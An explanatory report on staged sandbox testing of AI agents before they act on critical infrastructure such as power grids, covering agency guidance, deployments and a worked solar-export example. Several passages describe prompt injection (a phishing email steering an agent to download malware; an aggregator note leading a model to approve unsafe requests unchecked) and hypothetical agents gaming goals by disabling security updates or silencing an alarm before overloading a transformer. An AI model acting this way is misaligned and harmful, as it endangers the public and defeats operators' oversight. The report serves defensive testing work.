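# Sandbox testing of AI agents before they are used in critical infrastructure

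## What are AI agents used for in critical infrastructure, and what is a sandbox?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The organisations that run these systems have begun to use AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan a task and then carry it out through other software. In sandbox testing, an agent first acts in an isolated environment, the sandbox, where its mistakes cannot affect live equipment. Several governments' cyber agencies now advise operators to test AI away from live systems before using it in them.

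How much harm a mistake could do depends on which machines the agent can reach, and industrial sites arrange their machines in layers.

### The layers of an industrial site

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, invoices and personnel files. OT is also used outside factories. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and allied agencies, counts fire control and door access systems as OT, along with industrial controls. A wrong command to any of these systems can move physical equipment.

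Engineers often describe the layers with the Purdue model, which has levels numbered from 0 to 5. An electrical substation, where transformers lower the voltage of long-distance lines for local use, shows how it works:

- Level 0 holds the field devices that touch the physical process, such as the temperature sensor inside a transformer.
- Level 1 holds local controllers, such as the small computer that switches on the transformer's cooling fans.
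- Level 2 holds local supervision, such as the screen on which an operator watches the temperature and opens or closes circuit breakers, the heavy switches that interrupt the current.
- Level 3 covers the whole site or region. A typical machine here is the historian, a database that stores years of readings.
- Level 4 is the business network, with machines such as the server on which planners schedule maintenance.
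- Level 5 is the wider corporate network, with the company's email server. CISA and its partners treat levels 4 and 5 as one.

Some of the systems in these layers matter especially for an AI agent. A programmable logic controller, at level 1, reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a cycle that repeats many times a second. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, at level 2, collects readings from many such controllers, often over long distances, shows operators the alarms and sends their commands back to the controllers.

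A safety system is separate from both. It has its own sensors and logic, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Chemical plants use safety instrumented systems for this. At a substation, protection relays play a similar role by opening a breaker when they detect a short circuit. Engineers keep this equipment independent so that a fault in the control system, or a bad command from it, does not also disable the final safeguard. An agent with access to the SCADA system could open the wrong breaker, but it could not stop the relay from reacting unless it also had a route to the relay's settings.

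### Fixed logic, predictive models and agents

Most of the automation in a plant is fixed control logic. Engineers write much of it in ladder logic, a graphical programming language that resembles a wiring diagram. The program always produces the same output from the same inputs and stored state, and an engineer can find the rung, or line of logic, that started a fan.

Plants have also used predictive machine learning for many years. In these systems, an algorithm derives the rules from past data instead of a person writing them. CISA and its partners give a hypothetical example of a model that uses a generator's sensor data and maintenance records to forecast a failure 30 days ahead. If the forecast is wrong, the company may replace a part too early, but a maintenance planner decides whether to act on it.

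An agent can close that gap because it takes actions as well as producing outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries published in May 2026, lists an agent's usual parts as a large language model (LLM), external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. An LLM is a model trained on text that responds to instructions in ordinary language. Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to prepare a transformer for maintenance. The LLM breaks the request into steps and calls a tool, perhaps a program that calculates the current on every line. It then reads the result, chooses the next step and continues until it judges the task complete. The last step might be a report to the engineer or a command to a breaker, depending on the tools and permissions that the operator has given the agent.

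This makes an agent harder to check than a controller. The sequence of steps does not exist until the agent runs, so nobody can inspect it beforehand. LLM developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same request can lead to different actions from one run to the next. Engineers can therefore learn only a little about how an agent will behave from reading its program or watching a single good run.

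Language models also have a weakness in work that involves physics. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model to predict text does nothing to enforce the laws of electric circuits. An LLM can write a fluent operating schedule that overloads a line, with no sign of the error in the text. To prevent this, the paper proposes that the LLM interpret the request and plan, a conventional solver do every calculation, and a separate check compare the result with physical and operating limits before any number reaches the operator. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports failure.

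Agents that read text can also be deceived. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Some agents contain no language model. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose the actions that earn the highest score. In a plant, the score might combine output, energy use and stability, and the actions are valve positions or switching commands. Such an agent typically takes measurements as input instead of text, so hidden instructions in an email cannot steer it, although false sensor readings can.

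### Where operators use AI now

The agencies' December 2025 guidance places predictive models and other machine learning mostly at Purdue levels 0 to 3, and LLMs mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network.

| Purdue level | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models or to identify significant deviations |
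| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | LLMs and agents for business processes; analysis of exported OT data; threat detection |

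Timing partly explains the split. A controller may have milliseconds to respond, while an LLM can take seconds. The agencies list delay among the obstacles to using AI in OT and note that it matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California use a generative AI tool, Neutron Enterprise, to search millions of pages of technical reports and regulations, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). This use involves no AI agent acting on the plant.

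The California Independent System Operator (ISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses LLM-based agents to advise its staff. The staff also oversee reliability across much of the western United States, and each day they receive more than 500 new requests to take generating units out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. The agents review requests overnight. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, reports that the system analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the human reviewers start work. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the software, and the article doesn't give a figure for how many problems the agents miss. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and watch critical outages for emerging problems. Human reviewers make the final decision, a limit the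 ISO set at the pilot stage, when *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, said the tool's suggestions would "remain advisory". Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that grid operators tested each of four agents separately during the pilot instead of waiting for the complete system.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents directly control the unit that uses an amine solvent to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built the agents, first made a simulator of the plant, trained them on it and evaluated their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions in place. Yokogawa reports reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine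 and steam use and about 5 per cent in electricity use. These are early results from the supplier, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

China's State Grid has both kinds in Zhejiang province. In the city of Jiaxing, a virtual dispatcher named Qihang raises alerts, generates work tickets and makes automated calls, while human dispatchers make the decisions. China Daily (2025) reported that one dispatcher used it to handle a tripping fault a few hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. In Xinchang County, a pilot system issues the commands itself. On 12 June 2026, a surge in solar output there reversed the flow of power through the local network. The agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operation of five lines, which ended the reverse flow, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation*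 (2026). The state news agency's article does not describe any testing before the pilot.

In these cases, reinforcement-learning systems, each trained for a particular control task, take the actions, while the LLM-based agents advise. The two reinforcement-learning systems already do more than most of the models in the agencies' table for levels 0 to 3, which mainly detect, forecast and recommend.

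Nobody has a full count of such systems. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities in September 2026 to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the extent of that use "remains unclear". It also reports that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously but declined to say which ones. The companies' own records may also be incomplete. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

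### Sandboxes, simulators and testbeds

People loosely use several terms for the places where an agent can make mistakes without consequences. An imaginary substation can show how these terms differ. It has two transformers, each able to carry 40 megawatts, that together supply a town drawing 50 megawatts on a winter evening. A maintenance agent decides to disconnect the first transformer at six o'clock.

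A **sandbox** is a test environment isolated from the real system. The agent's command goes to a stand-in for the breaker, and no network route leads to the real one. A sandbox doesn't have to be realistic. A very simple one might answer "breaker open" to every command, without showing the agent any overload the command would have caused in the real system.

A **simulator** calculates the consequences of an action. Here it would show all 50 megawatts moving to the second transformer, 25 per cent more than that transformer can carry. Simulators are not always isolated, though. Control rooms run them beside live systems to study the next few hours, and an agent working there might have access to both the simulator and the live system.

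Suppose the agent now moves the job to three in the morning, when the town draws 35 megawatts. A general simulator of a two-transformer substation finds no problem. A **digital twin** might find one, because it models this particular substation and receives its current data. If the second transformer's fans failed on Tuesday and its safe limit has dropped to 30 megawatts, the twin shows an overload. However, if the data link to the twin can also carry commands back to the substation, the twin is no longer isolated. One-way transfer out of the OT network prevents this, and CISA and its partners recommend it for AI systems in general.

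A **testbed** is a facility for repeated trials. For this substation, it might be a room with the same models of controller, relay and operator screen, which technicians can reset after each trial. Some of the equipment may be simulated.

With **hardware in the loop**, a real device works inside a simulated process. Engineers might take a relay identical to the substation's, load it with the substation's own settings and connect it to a simulator that feeds it the voltages and currents it would measure on site. When the relay sends a trip signal, the simulator opens the simulated breaker and recalculates the network. If someone lowered the relay's trip setting years ago and never updated the software model, this test can expose the difference. It also shows the relay's real delay. A virtualised controller, a software copy of the device, is quicker to set up and adequate when the physical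 effects do not matter.

A single trial can combine all of these. An agent can also use a sandbox during ordinary work. Rojas and colleagues describe a research system, Grid-Agent, in which one agent plans a fix for a grid problem and a second validates it in a sandbox.

A **regulatory sandbox** is a legal arrangement under which a company develops or tests a product with a regulator supervising. The EU AI Act uses the term in this sense. Despite the name, it need not involve an isolated computer environment. The substation's owner could join one and, if its terms allowed, try the agent on the live breaker. Another owner could run fully isolated tests without a regulator. A supplier who says its agent was tested in a sandbox may mean either kind, and only the isolated kind guarantees that the agent's mistakes during testing didn't affect the town's electricity.

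## Who recommends sandbox testing, and for what reasons?

Most of the advice to test AI away from live equipment comes from government cyber agencies, in the joint guidance of December 2025 and May 2026. The US standards institute NIST has started work on its own guidance, and an international group of AI researchers has written a more general principle about testing agents before release. None of this advice is binding on operators. The recommendations also differ on how much testing should be done, who should do it and whether it needs a sandbox.

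### The December 2025 principles for OT

CISA and its partners say operators should test an AI system in stages, beginning on infrastructure built for testing. Even a crude set-up is useful at this stage because engineers can quickly make changes and test again. As the system matures, operators can move to more realistic equipment that is still separate from the live plant, including hardware in the loop. They should put the system into production, meaning live operation, only after "sufficient testing" on that equipment. Even that move is "for additional testing", so the trials continue after the system goes live.

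The agencies do not specify how many trials, how low an error rate or how much realism would be "sufficient". In their worked example, an imaginary company wants to forecast generator failures. It aims for 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and it sets a limit of 80 per cent on network bandwidth, but it asks only that false alarms be "rare". An operator who copied the example could judge whether the model was delivering the intended benefits, but would have no error rate above which to reject it.

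Elsewhere in the same document, CISA and its partners advise operators only to consider test infrastructure "if possible". They don't explain the qualifier, but cost is a likely reason, since a small water utility may own one controller of a given type and have no spare to test on. Instead of running early tests themselves, operators can ask the supplier what it tested and whether those tests covered things like operating system versions and communication protocols. They then rely on the supplier's account of tests on its own equipment.

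The agencies treat much of this testing as ordinary engineering. They tell operators to integrate AI "the same as any new OT systems", which includes checking for delays, incompatible equipment and unapproved network connections. They are firmer about what AI may do. They say operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision (a human in the loop), and that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. The US National Security Agency, a co-author, kept this emphasis in its press summary of the principles. It listed testing and monitoring, human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms among the key measures, but not separate test environments (NSA, 2025).

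### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using sandbox environments "to test agent behaviour before production deployment". The recommendation appears in their guidance on red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The agencies address that part of the guidance mainly to the developers and suppliers of agents, but suggest that operators consult it when choosing a product.

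The agencies recommend that operators deploy agents in phases. An agent starts with narrow access and little independence. The operator evaluates it continuously and uses the results to widen its scope or take access away. The agencies also include sandboxing in this advice, but as one way to restrict what a working agent can reach.

Under this guidance, organisations in every phase should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and designers should make sure that an agent approved for such tasks can't move on to riskier ones by itself. Even an agent that performed perfectly in a sandbox would not qualify to disconnect a transformer that a town depends on.

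The agencies are cautious partly because they have a low opinion of current tests. They write that the results of many agent security evaluations may change with small differences in wording or from one scenario to the next, and that these evaluations may "only partially capture real-world deployment conditions". In their view, these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Such tests can still expose faults, but they are weak evidence that none remain.

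The same doubt may explain why the conclusion of the agencies' guidance lists strong governance, explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites", but not sandbox tests. An appendix of security prerequisites mentions a "sandboxed environment", but as the place where developers should build the system's infrastructure.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote about agents in IT environments and refer readers to the December principles for governance in OT. The testing section of those principles has no advice specific to agents, so a plant operator who wants to connect an LLM-based agent to a SCADA system has to combine the two documents.

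The guidance comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Reinforcement-learning systems already control equipment at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia and in Xinchang County, China, but none of these agencies has authority in either country.

### NIST's planned profile and the Singapore Consensus

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In April 2026 it announced a version adapted for critical infrastructure, called a profile. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) list the needs that the profile will address, including rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour, which means that the same input always leads to the same output. LLM-based agents usually do not behave deterministically. Sheh and Stanley give the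 example of an agent that responds to cyber incidents autonomously, with tested guardrails, which are limits on what it can do. They do not mention sandboxes.

NIST doesn't appear to have followed the concept note with a draft of the profile. In June 2026 the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed only the concept note, and there was no sign of a draft by early December. In September NIST released a draft revision of its general OT guidance, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), but the bulletin announcing it lists no changes about AI.

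More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers and companies from China, took part in the July 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name "validated deployment" as one of ten principles for managing the risks. Under this principle, the evaluation and the conditions for release depend on the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the setting and the range of things the agent can do. An agent that can open breakers would have to meet stricter conditions than one that drafts maintenance reports.

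The principle also divides the work among three groups. Developers build the test environments and grading methods. Deployers, such as a power company, decide how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it. Independent evaluators check the agent in realistic environments that change as it acts. Bengio and colleagues want the agent to be reassessed continually while it operates, rather than approved only once.

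This principle goes further than the word "sufficient" because it gives an operator a reason to demand more testing in one case than in another. It still sets no pass mark, and it covers agents in every industry. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the testing and deployment stage has fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life.

### Reasons that apply to any new control software

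Physical damage is the most familiar reason to test away from live equipment. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast an AI model's failure at a bank, which might give a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which could leave people without power or water. Engineers can restore a program from a backup, but that won't repair a burnt-out transformer or help people who have already drunk contaminated water.

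This reason is much stronger for some actions than for others. If an agent opens the wrong breaker, an operator can often close it within minutes, and an agent that only reads temperatures doesn't move any equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The owner of the two-transformer substation might therefore let an agent read live temperatures early on, while still sending its breaker commands to a sandbox.

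A sandbox also lets engineers test an agent on events that would be too risky to cause on a real network. For example, they can simulate an overheating transformer a hundred times to see how the agent reacts. Engineers test protection relays on simulated faults for the same reason, so this benefit is not specific to AI.

Pendleton and colleagues also worry that dependence on AI could slowly become irreversible. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene or change course, and they warn that fixing problems could become prohibitively costly once AI is part of the infrastructure. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. CISA and its partners likewise warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually.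 A sandbox test lasting a few weeks would not reveal that loss, but it could find faults in the agent while staff still knew how to work without it.

Faults also spread. At the substation, the loss of one transformer can overload the other and disconnect the whole town. Conventional software can start such a chain too, but CISA and its partners think AI may add to the risk because it leaves less slack between one step and the next.

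With several agents, errors can spread through the software as well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system in which separate agents plan, retrieve information and act. A small coordination flaw makes them keep replanning and handing tasks back and forth until computing resources run short. Some agents then produce false information, which others accept as true. Bengio and colleagues say deployers should look for behaviour that emerges from such interactions even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. The California ISO's pilot, in which grid operators tested four agents separately, could catch faults in each agent but not faults that arise only when the agents work together.

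Faults can spread, which is a good reason to isolate a test, but a sandbox that contains only one substation can't show a failure travelling to the next. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems designed for uncertainty that can be described statistically also struggle with cascading failures and with crises beyond their training assumptions. They propose bounded autonomy, which keeps the AI's freedom to act within set limits. Those limits would still protect the network in a crisis that no tester had thought to simulate.

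Speed is a less straightforward reason for sandbox testing. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. But protection relays act within a fraction of a second, far faster than most LLM-based agents, without an operator approving each trip. Engineers accept this because a relay's task is narrow and they can examine its settings beforehand.

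AI agents work faster than the people who used to do the same tasks. The California ISO's agents process about one outage request a second, and no human could check the reasoning behind each result at that rate. Speed matters less while human reviewers make the final decision. If the agents could approve outages themselves, many wrong approvals might go through before anyone noticed the first. The less time people have to catch errors in live operation, the more an operator needs to find them beforehand. Requiring human approval or limiting the rate of actions can also reduce the risk, including from faults that the tests missed.

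### Reasons specific to agents

Unlike fixed control logic, an LLM-based agent can respond differently to the same request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to the model's randomness, differences in the context it works from, and changes in its surroundings. Turning off the randomness would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a second run might start with a longer record of earlier messages or a sensor reading that had changed by half a degree. Reinforcement-learning agents need not have the same weakness, since engineers can set a trained agent to always choose the action it rates highest.

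Because of this variation, an operator needs many trials of the same task, and a sandbox makes them practical. Engineers can reset the simulated substation to the same state, repeat the request and compare what the agent does each time. On a live network they would have to wait for similar conditions and could never reproduce them exactly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend giving the model the same prompt several times to bring out the full range of its behaviour, and by that standard a supplier's demonstration of one successful run is poor evidence.

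Agents can also combine their tools in ways that nobody planned. Conventional programs have unexpected interactions too, but their developers wrote the steps in advance. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's view that an incident may result from the order and combination of tool calls, without any failed login or compromised machine. At the substation, an agent might have permission to silence an alarm for maintenance and to move load between transformers. Each action is safe in the right circumstances, so a test of each tool on its own would find nothing wrong. But if the agent silences the temperature alarm on the second transformer and then moves all the load onto it, the operators may not learn of the overload in time.

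Some of these sequences are shortcuts to the agent's goal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. A sandbox could reveal this, but only if it included the updates and the testers checked whether they were still enabled. If the testers measured only uptime, the agent would pass with a high score.

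Testers cannot try every sequence of tool calls an agent might make. An agent that has ten tools and makes six calls has a million possible sequences, not counting the different settings for each call. Developers have begun to automate the search. Bengio and colleagues describe Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses one AI agent to build test environments for another and run it through them. Language models then score the records, and people review the most worrying cases. This covers more possibilities than manual testing, but still only a sample of them.

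The agencies recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, so that a mistake or an attack does less damage. This restriction also lets a sandbox test cover much more of what the agent could do. For example, cutting an agent's tools from ten to three reduces the number of possible six-call sequences from a million to 729.

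## How does a staged test programme work?

A staged test programme moves an agent from a simulated plant to a real one in steps, with a check before each. In the first three stages (software simulation, virtual controllers and hardware in the loop), engineers replace simulated parts with real ones. The agent then moves to the live network, where the operator gradually lets it do more. At first the agent only records what it would have done (shadow mode). Later it gives advice that an operator must approve, and in the last stage it carries out a limited range of actions by itself.

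Published test sequences differ in detail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists six steps for agents trained by trial and error, from offline evaluation to full deployment, with shadow mode fourth. None of these steps has a person approve each action. That makes sense for a controller that acts many times a second, but a solar plant's request to export more power can wait a few minutes for an operator's approval.

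### What the programme inherits from acceptance testing

Engineers have tested control equipment in stages for decades. In a factory acceptance test, the buyer watches the supplier run the finished equipment at the factory, usually with simulated signals in place of real ones from the plant. In a site acceptance test, engineers repeat the important checks after installation, which can reveal errors such as a swapped cable or a wrong network address. Both tests follow a written list of steps with an expected result for each.

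In virtual commissioning, engineers connect the control program to a simulation of the plant and debug it before they load it onto the real controller. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work for a programmable logic controller. Engineers select and install the hardware, write the program, look for logical errors in an offline simulation, and then tune timers and control loops on site.

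A test programme for an agent can keep the written steps and expected results used in conventional testing. Conventional tests usually run each case once because fixed logic gives the same output every time, but an agent's output can vary, so testers have to repeat each scenario. They also have to give the agent misleading information, make its tools fail, and test again whenever the model changes.

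### An example: raising the export limits of solar plants

Solar plants raise the voltage of the line they feed, roughly in proportion to the extra power multiplied by the line's resistance. The voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, the level engineers designed the line for. On sunny days with little demand, a utility may cap what the plants export to keep the voltage within this range.

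Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested language-model agents on this task, using a simulated distribution line with 26 solar plants. Each request is for higher export limits for a group of two to five plants, and the agent can approve all or part of it, reject it or pass it to a person. The agent can use tools to estimate the state of the line, predict the effect of a change, read customers' smart meters and try out part of the change.

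Suppose three plants ask to export another 600 kilowatts through a cable that has 60 per cent more resistance than the utility's records show. The highest voltage on the line is 1.035. Using those records, the utility's software predicts a rise of 0.010, to 1.045, so the request looks safe. If the whole rise comes from that cable, the true rise is 0.016 and the voltage reaches 1.051.

### Software simulation

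At this stage everything except the agent is simulated, including every tool it calls, from the meter readings to the command that changes a limit. The simulation should contain two versions of the line. One represents the physical line and is hidden from the agent, and the other contains the utility's records, in which testers can plant errors. Xia's test uses this design, with a hidden evaluator that scores each decision against the version that represents the physical line. With only one version, the agent and the evaluator would both calculate 1.045, and the evaluator would score an unsafe approval as correct.

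Testers can reset the line and submit the same request ten times. Xia ran each case only once for each model and set of instructions in the main experiment, and twice in a later one. That is enough to compare agents over many requests, but it shows little about how much one agent's answers to the same request vary.

To test a misleading input, Xia added a note from an aggregator, a company that manages many small plants, saying that verification was not required. The note led Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Inputs can also be misleading without an attacker. For example, a distribution line has three live conductors, called phases, and if the records list a plant on the wrong phase, the software adds the voltage rise to the wrong conductor.

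Testers can also make the tools fail. They might withhold a meter reading, or have the command tool reply "accepted" while leaving the export limit unchanged. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, warns that a successful reply from a tool does not show that the service has recovered. In the solar example, the agent should check the limit after trying to change it, and call an operator if it cannot check.

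These runs are cheap. The 1,500 runs in Xia's main experiment cost $61 in model fees, from about 0.2 cents a run for the smallest model to 7 cents for the largest. Engineers' time costs far more, because someone has to build the line model and decide which errors to introduce. This stage can expose poor reasoning, misuse of tools and too much trust in a message, but the simulated plants carry out every command instantly unless programmed otherwise.

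### Virtual controllers

Next, engineers replace the simulated command tools with software copies of the plants' controllers, loaded with the settings used on site. The control program and the communication software are now real, while the line, the solar panels and the controller hardware remain simulated.

This stage exposes faults in the connection between the agent and the controllers. The agent might send "600", meaning kilowatts, to a controller that expects a percentage. A controller in local mode might refuse remote commands, or two commands might arrive in the wrong order. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) adds that real communication software can carry a command out of the test network, so engineers need to isolate the network even though the plant is simulated.

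Engineers can run many virtual controllers at once, so the trials remain quick. But the engineers need the manufacturer's software and an accurate copy of the site's settings, and an old controller may have no virtual version. A virtual controller on an office computer also doesn't reliably show how fast the actual device runs.

If the agent misunderstands a controller, engineers may have to change the description of a tool or its inputs. They should then repeat the earlier simulation runs, because an agent chooses its actions partly from those descriptions. A correction that fixes the units could also change when the agent reads a meter.

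### Hardware in the loop

At this stage, a real controller and perhaps a real inverter work with a simulated power line. The inverter converts a solar panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, used this method for an AI system that coordinates inverters and batteries to steady the voltage. The centre's *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes how the team started with simulation, then connected commercial inverters and battery hardware to a real-time grid simulator. The engineers could then see whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed, problems their earlier simulations had not captured. Xia's agents have not been through this stage, and Xia's paper lists tests with real inverters as a next step.

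Real hardware adds little if the test leaves out the physical process. Liu and colleagues demonstrated an agent that writes and installs control programs for a sorting line, with coloured lights in place of the conveyor motor, sensor and robot arm. The program ran on a real computer and the lights changed correctly. But a light cannot jam or overshoot, so the demonstration could not expose a program that required more than a motor could deliver.

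Hardware can also cause damage. Singh and colleagues say that emergency stops and other physical limits must work independently of the AI. A software stop command is not independent if it waits in the same blocked queue as the agent's commands. Before moving to hardware, engineers should deliberately send old and delayed commands, measure how the protective relay responds, and make sure that a restart does not restore the agent's authority without warning.

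The trials are slow because real devices cannot run faster than real time. Three hundred runs of a ten-minute scenario take 50 hours, not counting time to reset the equipment. A laboratory also needs the simulator, the devices and staff who can work safely with them. Engineers therefore select the cases where timing and device behaviour matter most. If an inverter takes eight seconds to obey a command and the earlier stages used a one-second delay, engineers can put the longer delay into the simulation and repeat the affected runs there.

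### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the line, the plants and the requests are real, but the agent's commands go to a log instead of the equipment. Human operators or the existing control system still make the decisions. As with a digital twin, data should flow only from the live system to the test environment.

Live data contain faults that testers did not think of. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, lists missing data, fragile connections, false alarms passed to staff, and employees' unrecorded corrections. In the solar example, an operator might allow for a meter that always reads high, although the records do not mention the error. The agent would keep rejecting that plant's requests until someone explained the difference.

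Shadow mode has a serious limitation because nobody sees the results of an action that the agent only proposed. If the agent would have approved the 600 kilowatts but the operator refused, the voltage stays at 1.035. Engineers can calculate what would have happened, but if they use the same wrong cable record, they will get 1.045 again. Measurements on the line can test the agent's judgement only when the operator happens to make the same change.

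The main drawback of a staged programme is the time it takes. *The Integrator Advantage* proposes a 90-day plan for a company's first agent, which may be long enough for one that handles invoices. A 90-day trial of the solar agent that began in October would end before the bright spring days when demand is low and the voltage is most likely to approach its limit.

### Advice that an operator must approve

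The agent can now influence the line, but only through an operator. It shows the operator the request, the predicted voltage and the readings behind the prediction, and the command is sent only after the operator confirms it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends enforcing this confirmation in the software that surrounds the model, so that the agent cannot skip it. It also recommends logging who called each tool, the values used, the result, and whether an operator overrode the agent. Such a log would fill the gap in utilities' records that Wilden reported.

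Engineers can now compare a predicted change with a measured one. They can also limit the harm from a wrong prediction by first raising the export limit only halfway. In the example, the software predicts that this half-step will raise the voltage by 0.005, but the actual rise is 0.008. The voltage reaches 1.043, which is still within the limit, and the gap between the predicted and actual rise gives the operator a reason to stop.

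The difference of 0.003 is only about twice the usual noise, however. In Xia's simulation, each smart-meter reading has a random error of about 0.001, so the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.0014. Xia's automatic check missed some wrong records for this reason, mostly when it could safely try only a quarter of the request. A second reading would help, although Xia notes that on-demand readings take minutes.

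People can fail at this stage too, because operators who get good advice from the agent for weeks may begin to approve it without looking. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* treats very short review times as a warning sign. A utility could also insert a few proposals it knows are unsafe, with a safeguard to stop them from being carried out, and count how many the operators catch. Reviews also take time, and forty a day at three minutes each would occupy an operator for two hours.

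### Limited autonomous action

In the last stage, the agent acts without approval within fixed limits. The same survey advises starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. A small increase in an export limit is one example, since the utility can lower the limit again and the meters show the result. The utility might let the agent approve small increases when the predicted voltage stays below 1.04 and have it send all other requests to an operator.

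A separate program, called a runtime check, should enforce these limits by testing each proposed action, including trial steps, before it takes effect. Xia's agents could try part of a change before deciding, and in 7 of the 1,027 runs in which they did so, the trial itself pushed the voltage above 1.05, by at most 0.07 per cent.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what conditions will stop a trial, because a team that has spent a year on an agent may otherwise find reasons to excuse the agent's first breach. In the paper's programme, testers introduce deliberate faults, such as sensors that disagree, only after a period of supervised operation. On a line that serves customers, engineers would do better to create those faults during the hardware stage and only watch for such faults in live operation.

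Sandia tested its voltage controller at two research sites in Lubbock, Texas, including a university microgrid with a data centre. The team ran the system for one full day with the controller on and another with it off, and reported that the voltage was closer to its target with the controller on. The result agrees with the laboratory tests, but weather and demand may have differed between the two days, and a rare fault would probably not appear in one day of operation.

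There is little evidence from this stage about language-model agents, even in IT. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* audited 22 systems that use language models and found only two that could make changes autonomously within set limits. None operated at the survey's supervised level, and neither autonomous system had a controlled measurement of its results in live service.

### When to move on and when to go back

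The criteria below are illustrative and do not come from any standard. A real utility would set its own based on how much harm a mistake could cause and how many trials it could run.

| Stage | Illustrative criterion for moving on | Illustrative reason to return |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | 200 requests, ten runs each: no voltage above 1.05, and the agent releases at least 70% of the power that is safe to release | Any approval that follows a misleading note: redesign and repeat |
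| Virtual controllers | 200 runs with late, repeated or refused commands: the agent reports every limit that failed to change | A change to a tool or its description: repeat the simulation |
| Hardware in the loop | 100 runs: no breach, and plants return to their old limits within 10 seconds of losing contact | A device slower than the simulation assumed: correct the simulation and repeat |
| Shadow mode | Six months including spring, at least 500 requests: engineers find no unsafe proposal | A wrong record that the agent did not notice: add the case to the simulation |
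| Operator approval | 300 approved changes: no breach, and the measured rise is within 0.004 of the forecast in 95% of cases | Any breach after an approved change: return to shadow mode |
| Limited autonomous action | Monthly review with no breach before any widening of the limits | Any breach, or a new version of the model: return to shadow mode or earlier |

The first criterion has two parts because an agent can avoid every breach by refusing everything. In Xia's tests, the safe requests were deliberately close to the limit, and a conventional check with a 1 per cent safety margin rejected all of them. Without extra instructions or an outside check, the agents released 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested in safe cases.

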